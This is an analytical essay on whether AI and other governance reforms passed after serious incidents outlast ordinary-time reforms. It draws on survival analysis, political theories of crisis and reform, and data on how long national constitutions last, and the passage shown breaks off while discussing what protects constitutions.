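# Do AI governance reforms adopted after a serious incident last longer than reforms passed in ordinary times?

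## What it means for a reform to last, and how to compare

AI governance is the laws, regulations and public bodies through which governments control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Many people who follow the subject expect strict rules to come only after an AI system has done serious harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the chief executive of an AI company had privately said the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident, because it would get governments to regulate. That remark is about whether rules pass. Some people also believe that rules passed after a disaster will last because of that origin, which is a separate claim that needs different evidence. Most of that evidence comes from older kinds of law: constitutions written after wars, rights charters, and safety and finance laws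 that followed disasters.

The European Union's AI Act contains a small example of the problem. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. In June 2026, the EU amended it to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products. In the same vote, lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, linked the ban to a scandal over the chatbot Grok a few months earlier.

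The ban does not yet show that laws prompted by a scandal last longer. It took effect only on 2 December 2026, as the Irish news site The Journal reported in *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, so it is too early to tell whether regulators will enforce it. It also covers one practice that few people will defend in public, while the high-risk rules cover hiring, schooling, credit and infrastructure. Any difference in how long they last may come from what they regulate rather than from whether a scandal prompted them.

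### Ruptures, incidents and ordinary times

A rupture is a break in political order, such as defeat in war, revolution or the collapse of a regime, after which a country rewrites its basic rules. Japan's 1946 constitution followed one. A serious incident is a smaller event in which a technology or an industry causes grave, visible harm, but the state continues under the same constitution. An ordinary-time reform is one that lawmakers adopt without a recent rupture or serious incident driving them. Ruptures and incidents can both open a reform window, a limited period in which a reform that opponents had blocked can pass.

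Some laws fit two of these descriptions. In 2025 the British Parliament made it a crime to create or request sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until after the Grok scandal, when ministers rushed it into effect for February 2026, as The Independent reported in *What to know about UK legal changes*. The law is an ordinary-time reform if sorted by when it was adopted, but a post-incident reform if sorted by when it took effect. Adoption is the better basis for sorting because legislators bargain over a law's content before they vote. The incident still matters to the law's later history, since without it the offence might not have taken effect for years.

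### On the books and in practice

Formal durability is how long a rule stays on the books without being repealed, replaced or weakened by amendment. Amendments that strengthen a rule don't count against its durability, because a safety law that legislators have made stricter has hardly failed. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) point out in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that the US Congress strengthens some significant laws soon after passing them and weakens others. Durability in practice is how long governments fund and enforce the rule and people obey it.

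A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other, which gives four combinations:

- Kept and obeyed. Mexico's constitution of 1917 allows a president one term, and no president has managed to break the limit, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*.
- Kept but symbolic. Much of the rest of the same Mexican document did not match the country's actual politics until the 1940s, and real political competition arrived only after amendments in the 1990s.
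- Repealed, though the practice continues. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026 and dropped the duty to keep a risk-management programme. The lawyers who wrote Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* think companies may run such programmes anyway, to show that they took reasonable care. This is a forecast, and nobody can yet check it.
- Repealed and gone. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. Vargas declared it void in 1937 and issued another with more room for the president.

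In a 2009 grid, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo divided the strength of institutions into enforcement and stability. They call rules that are stable but ignored "window dressing." Their grid differs from the list above only where enforcement is high and stability is low. Their category covers rules that people widely follow while legislators keep changing them, whereas the list above describes a habit that outlives its law.

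A rule's formal survival can be a misleading sign of whether it is enforced or has any effect. Levitsky and Murillo, in *Lessons from Latin America*, argue that limited enforcement is often a source of stability. People have little reason to repeal a rule that burdens nobody, so it may last because it is neglected. Compliance can also mislead. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) describe a kind of weakness they call insignificance, in which people comply with a rule that does not change how they act. For example, companies would fully comply with an AI law that required only the tests they already ran, but the law would have no effect.

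The Mexican case also shows that one document can hold both living and dead provisions, so it matters whether we count documents or provisions. *The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman 2016) traced all 268,935 provisions of US federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. Elkins and colleagues counted whole constitutions, and they consider a constitution ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. They concede that this definition may be too formal where a constitution has stopped working but nobody has abolished it. A country's name for a change can also misrepresent how much changed. South Korea has overhauled its constitution completely through amendments, while Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and called the result a new constitution.

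Delays are harder to classify. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the 2026 changes to the AI Act more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has mainly given itself more time. On that reading the high-risk rules are formally intact, but no company has yet had to obey them, so there is no record of how they last in practice. A postponement may or may not be the first stage of a retreat. Colorado's AI law was still waiting to take effect when the legislature rewrote it, a month before it was due to apply (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). It had been adopted two years earlier but had never bound anyone, so how long it lasted depends on whether the count starts at adoption or at application.

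### How to measure a lifespan that has not ended

Averaging the ages of only those laws that have ended gives a badly wrong estimate of how long laws last, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a country has passed ten safety laws. Legislators repealed four of them, after 2, 4, 5 and 8 years. The other six are still in force and are now 3, 6, 10, 12, 30 and 40 years old. Averaging only the repealed laws gives a lifespan of under five years, but that leaves out every law still in force. Averaging only the two oldest laws, which are famous, gives 35 years. Even the average age of all ten, 12 years, is too low as an estimate of lifespan, because the six laws still in force will get older before they end.

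Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods that also use the cases which have not ended. Statisticians call such cases censored. The law that is now 3 years old is good evidence about the first three years of a law's life and no evidence about the fourth, so it stays in the count up to age 3 and then drops out. At each age when a repeal happens, the method divides the repeals by the number of laws still in the count:

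| Age at repeal | Laws still in the count | Repeals | Share that ends | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 years | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 79% |
| 5 years | 7 | 1 | 14% | 67.5% |
| 8 years | 5 | 1 | 20% | 54% |

The last column is the product of the shares that got through each step, 0.9 × 0.875 × 0.857 × 0.8 = 0.54. A law in this country has about a 54% chance of lasting ten years, though with only ten laws the estimate is very rough. Real studies also include cases whose full lifespan is unknown. Of the 792 constitutions that Elkins and colleagues identified since 1789, 192 were still in force when they stopped counting.

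The fourth column gives the estimated hazard, the chance that a rule ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Hazard can change with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, an I-CONnect blog post by one of the same researchers, compares constitutions with Norwegian marriages. About 1 in 1,000 couples divorce in each of the first years. For couples who married in 1980, the rate climbs to 22 in 1,000 in the sixth year and then declines. The hazard for constitutions follows a similar curve but peaks later.

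We can use hazard to compare laws of different ages. In another invented example, 95% of the laws passed after incidents are still in force after 2 years, and 60% of the laws passed in ordinary times are still in force after 20. Both groups have a hazard of about 2.5% a year, so they are equally durable as far as we can tell. Using hazard matters for AI because most AI laws are so young that a high survival rate is little evidence that they will last.

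### Passing and lasting

Whether a reform passes and whether it lasts have partly different causes, and researchers have paid far more attention to passage. The political scientist Frances Lee, recommending the essay collection *Living Legislation*, called it amazing how little work anyone had done until recently on what happens to laws after enactment. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, argue that changes in who sits in Congress are a key reason laws pass, while the rise and fall of party strength is critical to whether they are later reversed.

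The chance that an attempt at reform produces a lasting law is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance that it survives once passed. The following numbers are invented:

| | Passes | Survives ten years, if passed | Lasting reform per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| After an incident | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Suppose that out of a hundred attempts at reform in ordinary times, five pass and four last, while out of a hundred attempts after an incident, fifty pass and twenty-five last. The reforms passed after an incident are less durable, since only half of them last compared with 80% of the others, but an attempt after an incident is still about six times as likely to produce a lasting law. At these passage rates, the share of post-incident reforms that last would have to fall to 8% before that advantage disappeared. Reforms adopted after incidents can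 therefore be less likely to last even if a lasting reform is most likely to come from an attempt made after an incident.

The calculation compares single attempts, but incidents do not come every year. If reformers can try once a year in ordinary times, and each try has an independent 4% chance of producing a lasting law, seven years of trying give them about a 25% chance of at least one. That is about the same as the chance from a single attempt after an incident, without the harm the incident causes. How far this weakens the case for waiting for an incident depends on how often incidents come and on whether repeated attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the same opponents block each one.

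### Why a fair comparison is hard

A measured gap in survival, such as the 80% and 50% above, could arise without incidents making any reform more fragile. In ordinary times, only the five best-supported of a hundred proposals pass, and well-supported reforms tend to last. After an incident, the same five pass, along with 45 that had been stuck. If 80% of the original five still last, they supply four of the 25 lasting reforms. The other 45 supply 21, a survival rate of 47%. The overall rate falls to 50% because the incident lets through proposals that had more opponents to begin with.

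The size of a law also complicates the comparison. If a crisis lets legislators pass larger laws, those laws will burden more people, who then have a reason to oppose them. A sweeping law passed after a disaster differs from a modest one passed in a quiet year in at least timing and size, and a simple comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Some crisis laws are also meant to be temporary. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends, which may only mean that the laws have served their purpose.

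A constitution's lifespan depends partly on the country that adopts it, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of adopting it after a crisis. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a coup roughly doubles the yearly risk that a constitution will end, and that defeat in war raises it by about half. A country that writes a constitution after a coup is presumably more likely than most to have another, so its constitution may end early because of the country's instability rather than the timing of its adoption. Researchers can adjust for wealth, ethnic division and later crises, as Elkins and colleagues did, but only for factors that have been measured across two centuries.

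There are also few calm cases to compare with. About half of all constitutional replacements come into force within three years of a change of regime. The other half doesn't represent ordinary times well, since it includes many of the 29 constitutions that the Dominican Republic has written since 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule. Sweden did replace a 165-year-old constitution in 1974 without an upheaval. The political scientist Peter Russell, whom Elkins and colleagues quote, therefore seems to have overstated the pattern when he claimed in 1993 that no liberal democracy had ever achieved comprehensive constitutional change outside a cataclysm such as revolution, world war or threatened breakup.

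Ordinary statutes allow closer comparisons than constitutions do, because the same legislature passes safety laws both after disasters and in quiet years. They are also more like AI rules. Most constitutions are entrenched, meaning that legal or political protections make them harder to change than an ordinary law. Colorado's AI law had almost no such protection, so a later legislature could rewrite it with an ordinary bill.

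## Theories of why a crisis should make reform stronger or weaker

Most theories about crises and reform explain why laws pass. The best known is in political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three processes that run more or less independently in Washington: officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections and swings in public mood change what politicians will risk. A reform passes when someone joins all three during a "policy window", another name for a reform window.

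Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms, such as oil spills or earthquakes, that move a problem to the top of the political agenda. The public and officials learn of the event at the same time, so an industry that had kept the problem quiet loses its advantage. Birkland also found that an event does little without people ready to use it. Earthquakes, which had a community of engineers and seismologists pressing for action, led to more policy discussion than hurricanes, which had no such community.

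Both accounts predict that reforms pass more often after disasters than in quiet years. American banking law fits that prediction. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, found that Congress was more likely to pass important statutes during and just after financial crises. Neither account covers what happens after the window closes, so their implication for whether reforms last is indirect. Because windows are short, lawmakers tend to adopt a proposal that is already finished, and its quality depends on work done before the event.

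### Why a crisis might make reform last

One argument that a crisis makes reform last longer is that it shows people what they want to avoid. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele uses the term "aversive constitutionalism" for drafting against a negative model. After a regime collapses in disgrace, drafters who disagree about the future can still agree on what to reject, and they write rules against it. The argument for durability also depends on a further assumption, that anyone who later wants to remove those rules has to defend something the public associates with the disaster.

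West Germany is the standard example. Scheppele recounts in *A Constitution Between Past and Future* (2008) that the drafters who met in Bonn in 1948 and 1949 all rejected Nazism, and many also blamed the Weimar constitution of 1919 for letting Hitler take power. They left out the president's emergency powers and allowed judges to ban parties hostile to the constitution. One delegate, Theodor Heuss, objected that nationalist fantasies had done far more damage to Weimar than the wording of any article. Younger critics complained that the drafters were old men guarding against a dictator who was already dead.

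France's constitution of 1946 suggests that aversion to a past regime is not enough to make a constitution last. Its preamble opens with the victory over regimes that had tried to enslave and degrade human beings, but the constitution survived for only twelve years. The preamble lasted longer, since the constitution of 1958 refers to it and France's Constitutional Council ruled in 1971 that it was legally enforceable. Aversion may therefore protect principles better than it protects institutions. Even in West Germany, aversion weakened with time, since parliament added emergency powers to the constitution in 1968, though with more safeguards than the Weimar constitution had.

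Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) argues that new democracies set up international courts that can rule against their own laws because their leaders fear that extremists will replace them. In his view, giving up some power to an outside body makes it harder for a future government to dismantle democracy, because a breach of the treaty alerts opponents at home and abroad. An established democracy would give up as much power and gain little, since its institutions are already safe. New democracies should therefore be the keenest to sign, whereas rival theories predict that the great powers or the oldest democracies will lead.

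The negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950 fit this prediction closely. Moravcsik counted governments as supporters of a binding system if they wanted both a court with compulsory jurisdiction and a right for individuals to bring cases. All six new democracies (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both. Of the seven established democracies, only Belgium did, and it changed its position late. Greece and Turkey, which Moravcsik classed as unstable or undemocratic, were opposed. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the Convention's chief French advocate, asked whether Fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Matteotti, the socialist politician whom Fascists killed in 1924.

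That evidence shows which governments wanted to be bound, but not whether the Convention restrained them. The governments compromised by making both features optional, and the holdouts accepted them only later, so part of the Convention's strength comes from decisions made in calmer years. The Convention also failed to restrain Greece's military rulers, the kind of government it was meant for. They withdrew in 1969 when they faced condemnation for torture, and Greece returned only after they fell in 1974. More withdrawals like this, with few consequences for the governments that left, would be strong evidence against the theory.

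It is also unclear whether Moravcsik's result extends beyond postwar Europe. The political scientist Beth Simmons called the European findings persuasive, but she used data from more countries and years and found that governments commit to human rights treaties mostly because of socialization, meaning pressure and example from other states. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* objects that earlier tests, including Moravcsik's, looked at decisions that did not necessarily give an international body real authority.

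The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that public participation gives reform lasting authority. *We the People* (1991) separates normal politics, which most citizens barely follow, from rare constitutional moments, when a movement proposes a fundamental change, argues with its opponents for years and keeps winning public support. Ordinary politicians then lack the authority to undo the result until another movement does the same. His examples are the American founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and the New Deal of the 1930s. On this theory, a crisis strengthens reform only if it draws citizens into a long argument, so a law rushed through in the month after a disaster would get no special protection.

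Reconstruction is an awkward case for Ackerman's theory. Its amendments have stayed in the US Constitution, but Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting for much of the following century. The theory also risks being circular. Scheppele, in a criticism of the philosopher Hannah Arendt that also applies here, argues that constitutional moments look decisive only afterwards. If a period counts as a constitutional moment only when its results endure, no evidence could refute the theory. A fair test would have to measure participation first and durability later.

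Policy feedback is the argument that applies most easily to ordinary statutes. Paul Pierson developed it in the 1990s, partly to explain why the Reagan and Thatcher governments cut welfare programmes less than they had hoped. A law benefits some people and leads others to invest on the assumption that it will stay. Those people organise to defend it, which makes repeal politically risky. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared what happened to American reforms after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because new carriers had built their businesses on it. The 1986 tax reform unravelled as later Congresses restored tax breaks, and no comparable group had formed to defend it.

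Even the companies that a law burdens can come to prefer it. Romano points out that large banks can spread the cost of compliance over more business than small banks can, and that this cost keeps new competitors out. Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in 2015 that regulation could act as "a bit of a moat" around the firm.

Feedback can also lead to a law's repeal. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged the better-off among them for it. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Feedback therefore makes crisis reforms last longer only if crises produce laws with more organised supporters than opponents, and that does not follow from the theory. The theory would look wrong if laws that nobody had organised around or invested in lasted as long as other laws.

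### When people defend a limit

All these arguments assume that somebody will act when a government breaks a rule. The political scientist Barry Weingast showed in 1997 why it is hard to get people to act even when nearly everyone wants the rule to hold. Citizens can usually stop a ruler if enough of them resist, but someone who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing, so each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do.

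Suppose a constitution requires regular elections, and the president cancels one. The country has two groups, farmers and townspeople. Each group gets 8 points if elections go ahead and 4 if the president succeeds in cancelling them. Resisting costs a group 1 point, and it works only if both groups do it. The farmers' result comes first in each cell:

| | Townspeople resist | Townspeople stay at home |
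|---|---|---|
| Farmers resist | 7, 7 | 3, 4 |
| Farmers stay at home | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the farmers expect the townspeople to resist, they get 7 points by joining in and 4 by staying at home. If they expect the townspeople to stay at home, they get 3 points by resisting and 4 by staying at home. The townspeople face the same choice, so the country can settle into a stable pattern in which both groups resist a breach or one in which neither does. The same constitution limits the president only in the first case. A rule is self-enforcing when everyone expects resistance to a breach, because the president then has no reason to commit one.

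The more people lose by resisting, the more confident they must be that others will resist too. If the farmers think the townspeople will resist with probability *p*, resisting gives them 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 4 when *p* is above one in four. If the president sends in the army, so that resisting loses each group 3 points instead of 1, the farmers get 5 points if both groups resist and 1 if they resist alone. Then *p* has to be above three in four. Both groups still want elections as much as before, but they need far more confidence in each other to defend them.

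A president can make this harder by targeting one group at a time. If only the farmers lose their vote, the townspeople would lose 1 point by helping them and gain nothing immediately. They might still help if they expect to be next and think the farmers will return the favour. The farmers' help would then be worth 3 points to them, the difference between 7 and 4, so giving up 1 point now makes sense if their chance of being next is more than one in three.

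These payoffs do not depend on the written text. The text helps because everyone can see in advance what counts as a breach, and so can guess when others will act. A vague limit does this less well because the two groups may disagree about whether the president has crossed it. Scheppele reaches a similar view from history, that a constitution may depend most on whether a battered population treats its new institutions as real from the start. Choudhry, in *Resisting democratic backsliding*, writes that scholars of comparative politics drew a related lesson from Weimar, that constitutions play only a limited role in stopping democracies from decaying.

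A crisis can strengthen or weaken people's expectation that others will resist a ruler who breaks constitutional limits. A shared memory of dictatorship may make people readier to resist and more confident that others will. But war and collapse also scatter the parties, unions and churches through which people coordinate. Elkins and colleagues, who build on Weingast, add that later shocks also affect whether a ruler accepts the limits, because an executive who tolerated them in peacetime may find them too restrictive in a war. They give the example of Indira Gandhi, who suspended India's elections during the emergency of 1975–77. They also expect constitutions that are easy to amend to survive such pressure better, since a ruler can change the text instead of discarding it. But the amendment might remove the limit.

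Weingast's theory would be wrong if limits often held even when people expected nobody to defend them. This is hard to test because researchers rarely know what people expected before a breach, and may be tempted to infer it from what happened.

### Why a crisis might weaken reform

The political theorist Jon Elster sees a paradox in how constitutions get made. They bind people for generations, so their drafters should work calmly and impartially. But the public rarely accepts the trouble of writing a new one except in a crisis, and crises bring fear, threats and haste. The resulting constitution may suit the balance of power during the crisis and fail when that balance changes.

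One example is the French constitution of 1848, which Alexis de Tocqueville helped to draft and described in a secret memoir. According to Scheppele, Tocqueville recalled that fear of events outside drove its drafters further than they meant to go, and that they avoided examining issues fully in case they started an endless argument. The constitution they produced was nearly impossible to amend, and President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte overthrew it in 1851 during a deadlock with parliament.

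Elster has since softened the argument. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he accepts that passion can help as well as harm, and that without it the French assembly of 1789 might not have made a clean break with the past. Fear also had more than one effect in 1848, when the drafting committee moderated initially radical proposals after a crowd invaded the assembly. Elster concedes that the historical evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it can show which mechanisms are possible but not their net effect. Evidence that constitutions written in turmoil last at least as long as those written in calm times in similar countries would refute the original argument.

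Romano makes a parallel argument about financial statutes. A financial crisis frightens voters, and legislators who want to be re-elected feel they must pass something. They act before anyone knows what went wrong, so some of the rules are likely to fit the problem badly. Romano still expects these laws to stay on the books, even where they work badly. Opponents can block a bill at many points in Congress, so a law is as hard to repeal as it was to pass, and regulators tend to leave existing rules alone. Each crisis therefore adds new rules to the old ones, and regulation becomes more complicated. Romano calls this the iron law of financial regulation. Frequent repeal would count against it, and so would evidence that lawmakers diagnose causes as well in a crisis as they do later.

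In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. A problem exists but few people notice it; an alarming event makes the public enthusiastic about solving it; people realise how much a solution would cost; their interest declines; and another issue takes its place, leaving the first with little attention for a long time. Downs expected the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm to outlive it and keep having some effect, so the cycle threatens their budgets and political support more than their existence. If enforcement stayed just as strong after the public lost interest, that would be evidence against using the cycle to predict that reforms weaken.

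John Coffee, a professor of securities law, notes in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that securities reform seems to pass only after market crashes, a pattern that goes back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little reason to spend money on lobbying, while the financial industry is small, rich and organised. A crash makes investors angry enough to overcome the industry's advantage for a while. When they lose interest, the industry stays involved and wins exemptions, delays and lighter enforcement until the next crash. Coffee calls this cycle a "regulatory sine curve".

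According to *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (2013), Congress followed this path after the 2008 financial crisis, adopting new rules and then relaxing, revising or withdrawing some of them. Coffee (2018) described American policy since 2012 as moving almost entirely towards deregulation. This pattern is not a reason to wait for calmer times. Coffee was replying to critics who wanted to discourage legislation after crashes, and if reform can pass only after a crash, discouraging it then would prevent reform altogether.

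Ziegler and Woolley (2016) provide evidence against the downward half of the curve in *After Dodd-Frank*. They studied the politics that followed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed after the 2008 crisis, and found that small advocacy groups resisted the financial industry much more successfully than existing theories predicted. Coffee's mechanism depends on nobody watching after the public stops, but a few well-informed organisations may be enough to keep watch.

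Coffee's and Romano's predictions are partly compatible. A statute can stay in force, as Romano expects, while the agency that applies it grants exemptions and brings fewer cases, as Coffee expects. But they differ over what industry wants. If compliance costs protect large firms from competition, those firms should put little effort into repeal, and smaller firms should do most of the lobbying for it. In Coffee's account, large firms have the most to gain from weaker rules and the most money to spend on getting them. Lobbying records broken down by firm size would help settle this.

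### Can a democracy rewrite its constitution in calm times?

Peter Russell claimed that no liberal democracy had made comprehensive constitutional change outside a cataclysm. He was writing about Canada, where two attempts at a broad constitutional settlement had just failed, in 1990 and 1992, and he argued that a country needs to feel its back is to the wall before its leaders will settle their differences. His claim is close to the view that major reform is impossible without a disaster. If that were true, there would be no major reforms from ordinary times to compare with crisis reforms.

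Sweden adopted a new constitution without a crisis, in a process that took twenty years. A commission began work in 1954, the parties agreed in 1971 to keep the king but remove his remaining political power, and parliament approved the constitution in two votes, in 1973 and 1974, with an election between them. Much of the text described existing practice, because governments had depended on parliament rather than the king since 1917.

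Switzerland and Finland adopted new constitutions after Russell wrote in 1993, so they are evidence against the claim as a general rule but don't show that it was wrong about the past. The Swiss had considered a complete revision since the 1960s, but an ambitious 1977 draft was not adopted. In 1987 parliament asked for a more modest, orderly restatement of existing constitutional law, which voters approved in April 1999. Turnout was only a little over a third, so the vote is hard to describe as one of Ackerman's constitutional moments. Finland's constitution of 2000 merged four older constitutional laws and moved power from the president to parliament and the cabinet. The country had been through a severe recession and joined the European Union in the 1990s, but its political order had not broken down.

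Russell's claim is therefore false if comprehensive change means replacing the whole document, but it looks stronger if comprehensive change means changing how a country is governed. Switzerland mostly tidied up the text of its constitution and Sweden mostly wrote down existing practice, so Finland's shift of power is the best counterexample to the second version of the claim. All three countries followed the procedures in their old constitutions, so the definition that Elkins and colleagues use, read strictly, would count the new constitutions as amendments.

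The same researchers have a measure that could help test the argument quantitatively. They compared constitutional texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between constitutions before and after ordinary amendment. Scores for Sweden, Switzerland and Finland would show whether their constitutions look more like typical replacements or ordinary amendments. All three constitutions are still in force, and Sweden's is more than fifty years old, so constitutions drafted in calm times can last, though all three countries are rich and stable.

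The theories make different predictions about a reform adopted after a crisis:

| Theory | On the books | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy windows and focusing events (Kingdon, Birkland) | No prediction | No prediction |
| Aversive constitutionalism (Scheppele) | Rules against the rejected past last | They hold while people remember why they exist |
| Binding successors (Moravcsik) | Treaty commitments last | They hold if a breach brings opposition at home or abroad |
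| Constitutional moments (Ackerman) | Lasts if the public took part in a long debate | Later politicians respect it |
| Policy feedback (Pierson, Patashnik) | Lasts if it gains more organised supporters than opponents | Supporters press for enforcement |
| Coordination (Weingast) | The text may last either way | Holds only if people expect others to resist a breach |
| Bad conditions for drafting (Elster's original view) | Ends early | Works badly |
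| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | New agencies and programmes mostly survive | Support declines, but some effect remains |
| Regulatory sine curve (Coffee) | Lawmakers weaken parts of it | Enforcement fades until the next crisis |
| Iron law (Romano) | Lasts, and later laws add to it | Some rules fit the problem badly |

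## How long constitutions born of war and collapse survive

Elster's original argument predicts that constitutions written in a crisis end early, while aversive constitutionalism predicts that at least their rules against the old regime last. Choosing between such predictions requires the histories of many constitutions, and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton assembled the first comprehensive collection. Their data show fairly clearly what ends constitutions, but less clearly what protects them. The evidence on whether adoption after a crisis matters is thin and mostly indirect.

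### How the study works

Elkins and colleagues looked for every constitution in force between 1789 and 2006 in an independent state other than the United Kingdom. A document qualified if its title identified it as a constitution or basic law, its text made it the highest law, or it changed the basic pattern of authority by creating or suspending an executive or a legislature. Saudi Arabia has no formal constitution, but three royal decrees of 1992 qualified because they set up its system of government. Of the 792 constitutional systems they found, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82.

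Some of the counting rules affect how long constitutions adopted after a crisis appear to last. An interim constitution counts as a separate system, and countries coming out of a war often adopt one while they draft a permanent text. *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, an essay by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton on occupied countries, counts 75 interim constitutions among 825. These are supposed to end quickly, so including them can make post-crisis constitutions look more fragile than the permanent ones are. Two other rules lengthen the measured lifespans. The researchers recorded only the last event in each calendar year, which drops a handful of constitutions that began and ended in the same year, and they treated a constitution that a government merely ignored as still in force.

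They then estimated how the yearly risk of ending depends on events, on the country and on the constitution's design, using 12,454 country-years from 185 countries. Their main model assumes that the chance of surviving to age *t* follows a Weibull curve:

S(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^*p*]

Here *s* stretches or compresses the lifespan, and *p* sets how the hazard changes with age. The hazard is constant if *p* is 1 and falls as the constitution gets older if *p* is below 1. In the study, half of constitutions had ended by age 18, and 19% survived to 50. A curve through those two points has a *p* of about 0.86 and an *s* of about 28 years. On that curve the hazard falls only slightly with age, from roughly 4% a year at age five to 3% at age forty.

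In the raw data, the hazard peaks at around age ten and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions do not become stable until they are nearly fifty. A Weibull curve cannot have two peaks, but a model that assumes no particular shape gave about the same results.

The model gives the effect of each factor as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means the factor doubles the yearly risk that a constitution ends, and a ratio of 0.5 means it halves that risk. The chance of survival with the factor is the chance without it, raised to the power of the ratio. For example, judicial review, the power of a court to review laws, has a hazard ratio of 0.57. If a constitution without judicial review has a 50% chance of lasting 18 years, a similar constitution with it has a chance of 0.5^0.57, or about 67%.

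These are some of the ratios from the full model, which adjusts for all the factors at once:

| Factor | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Coup in the same year or the two years before | 2.21 |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 |
| Each new constitution in a neighbouring country in the past five years | 1.12 |
| Adopted since 1945, compared with before 1919 | 1.72 |
| A court can review laws | 0.57 |
| Each point of movement towards democracy around the time of adoption | 0.96 |
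| Foreign occupation around the time of drafting | No clear effect |

The neighbour effect shows that constitutions can end without any domestic crisis. Colombia's reform of 1990–91 reportedly gave Hugo Chávez the idea for the constitution that Venezuela adopted in 1999. More than half of constitutions survived even major shocks such as wars and coups.

### Seventeen years or nineteen

In the 2007 results, the mean lifespan of a constitution was 17 years. About 7% ended within two years, and 19% were still in force after 50, although another passage of the paper gives 25%. According to the Cline Center's summary of the team's 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years.

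Half the gap between 17 and 19 comes from comparing a mean with a median. The median, the age by which half of constitutions have ended, rose by only one year, from 18 to 19. The remaining year probably reflects corrections and additions to the data. In April 2007, the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* reported an average of 16 years from some 760 constitutions, and the team had 792 by July and 821 a year later.

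The 17-year mean is odd in any case. The Weibull curve above, which comes from the paper's own survival figures, has a mean of about 30 years because a few constitutions last a century or more. The 17-year figure must come from some other calculation. If it averages the ages that constitutions had reached by 2006, it understates full lifespans, as the average age of the ten invented safety laws did. The median of nineteen years is safer to use. In the book's *Conclusion*, Elkins and colleagues note that Thomas Jefferson proposed the same period as an expiry date for constitutions, so that the dead would not bind the living.

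The average lifespan of constitutions differs widely between regions. In the 2007 data, the mean was 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. The worldwide mean fell from 21 years for the period up to the First World War to 12 for the period since. Newer constitutions were still more fragile after the researchers adjusted for wealth, coups and the other factors in their model.

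In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, Jones (2025) found nearly the opposite for some regions. In Latin America and the Caribbean, constitutions from before the end of the Second World War lasted about 18 years on average, and later ones have lasted about 31. The comparison needs care because these figures must be averages of countries rather than of constitutions. Otherwise, Jones's average for all the region's constitutions, 15 years, could not be lower than both. Costa Rica's one postwar constitution, now more than 75 years old, therefore counts for as much as the Dominican Republic's ten. Jones also looked only at the Americas, Western Europe and Oceania, which leaves out the new states of Africa and Asia that wrote many of the short-lived postwar constitutions.

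Jones's list for Western Europe suggests how much the setting matters. Austria, Italy, West Germany, Portugal and Spain adopted or restored constitutions after war or dictatorship, while Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland adopted theirs in calmer conditions, and all nine are still in force. Constitutions seem to last in countries that become rich and democratic, whether or not they followed war or dictatorship, though a good constitution may have helped some of these countries become stable.

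*A Constitution I Am Used To?* (2025) reports that 14 of 18 Latin American countries have replaced their constitutions at least once since military rule ended there. Most of these countries became and remained democracies, so a constitution can be replaced even when the political change lasts.

### What protects a constitution

Elkins and colleagues expected constitutions to last longer when the public helped make them, because people are readier to defend a text they accept. Their example is Brazil's 1988 constitution. Citizens sent in proposals, and although the result was very long and unwieldy, it has outlived most others in the region. The researchers had no worldwide data on who took part in drafting, so they used approval rules as a proxy, recording whether a text needed a referendum or the vote of an elected convention.

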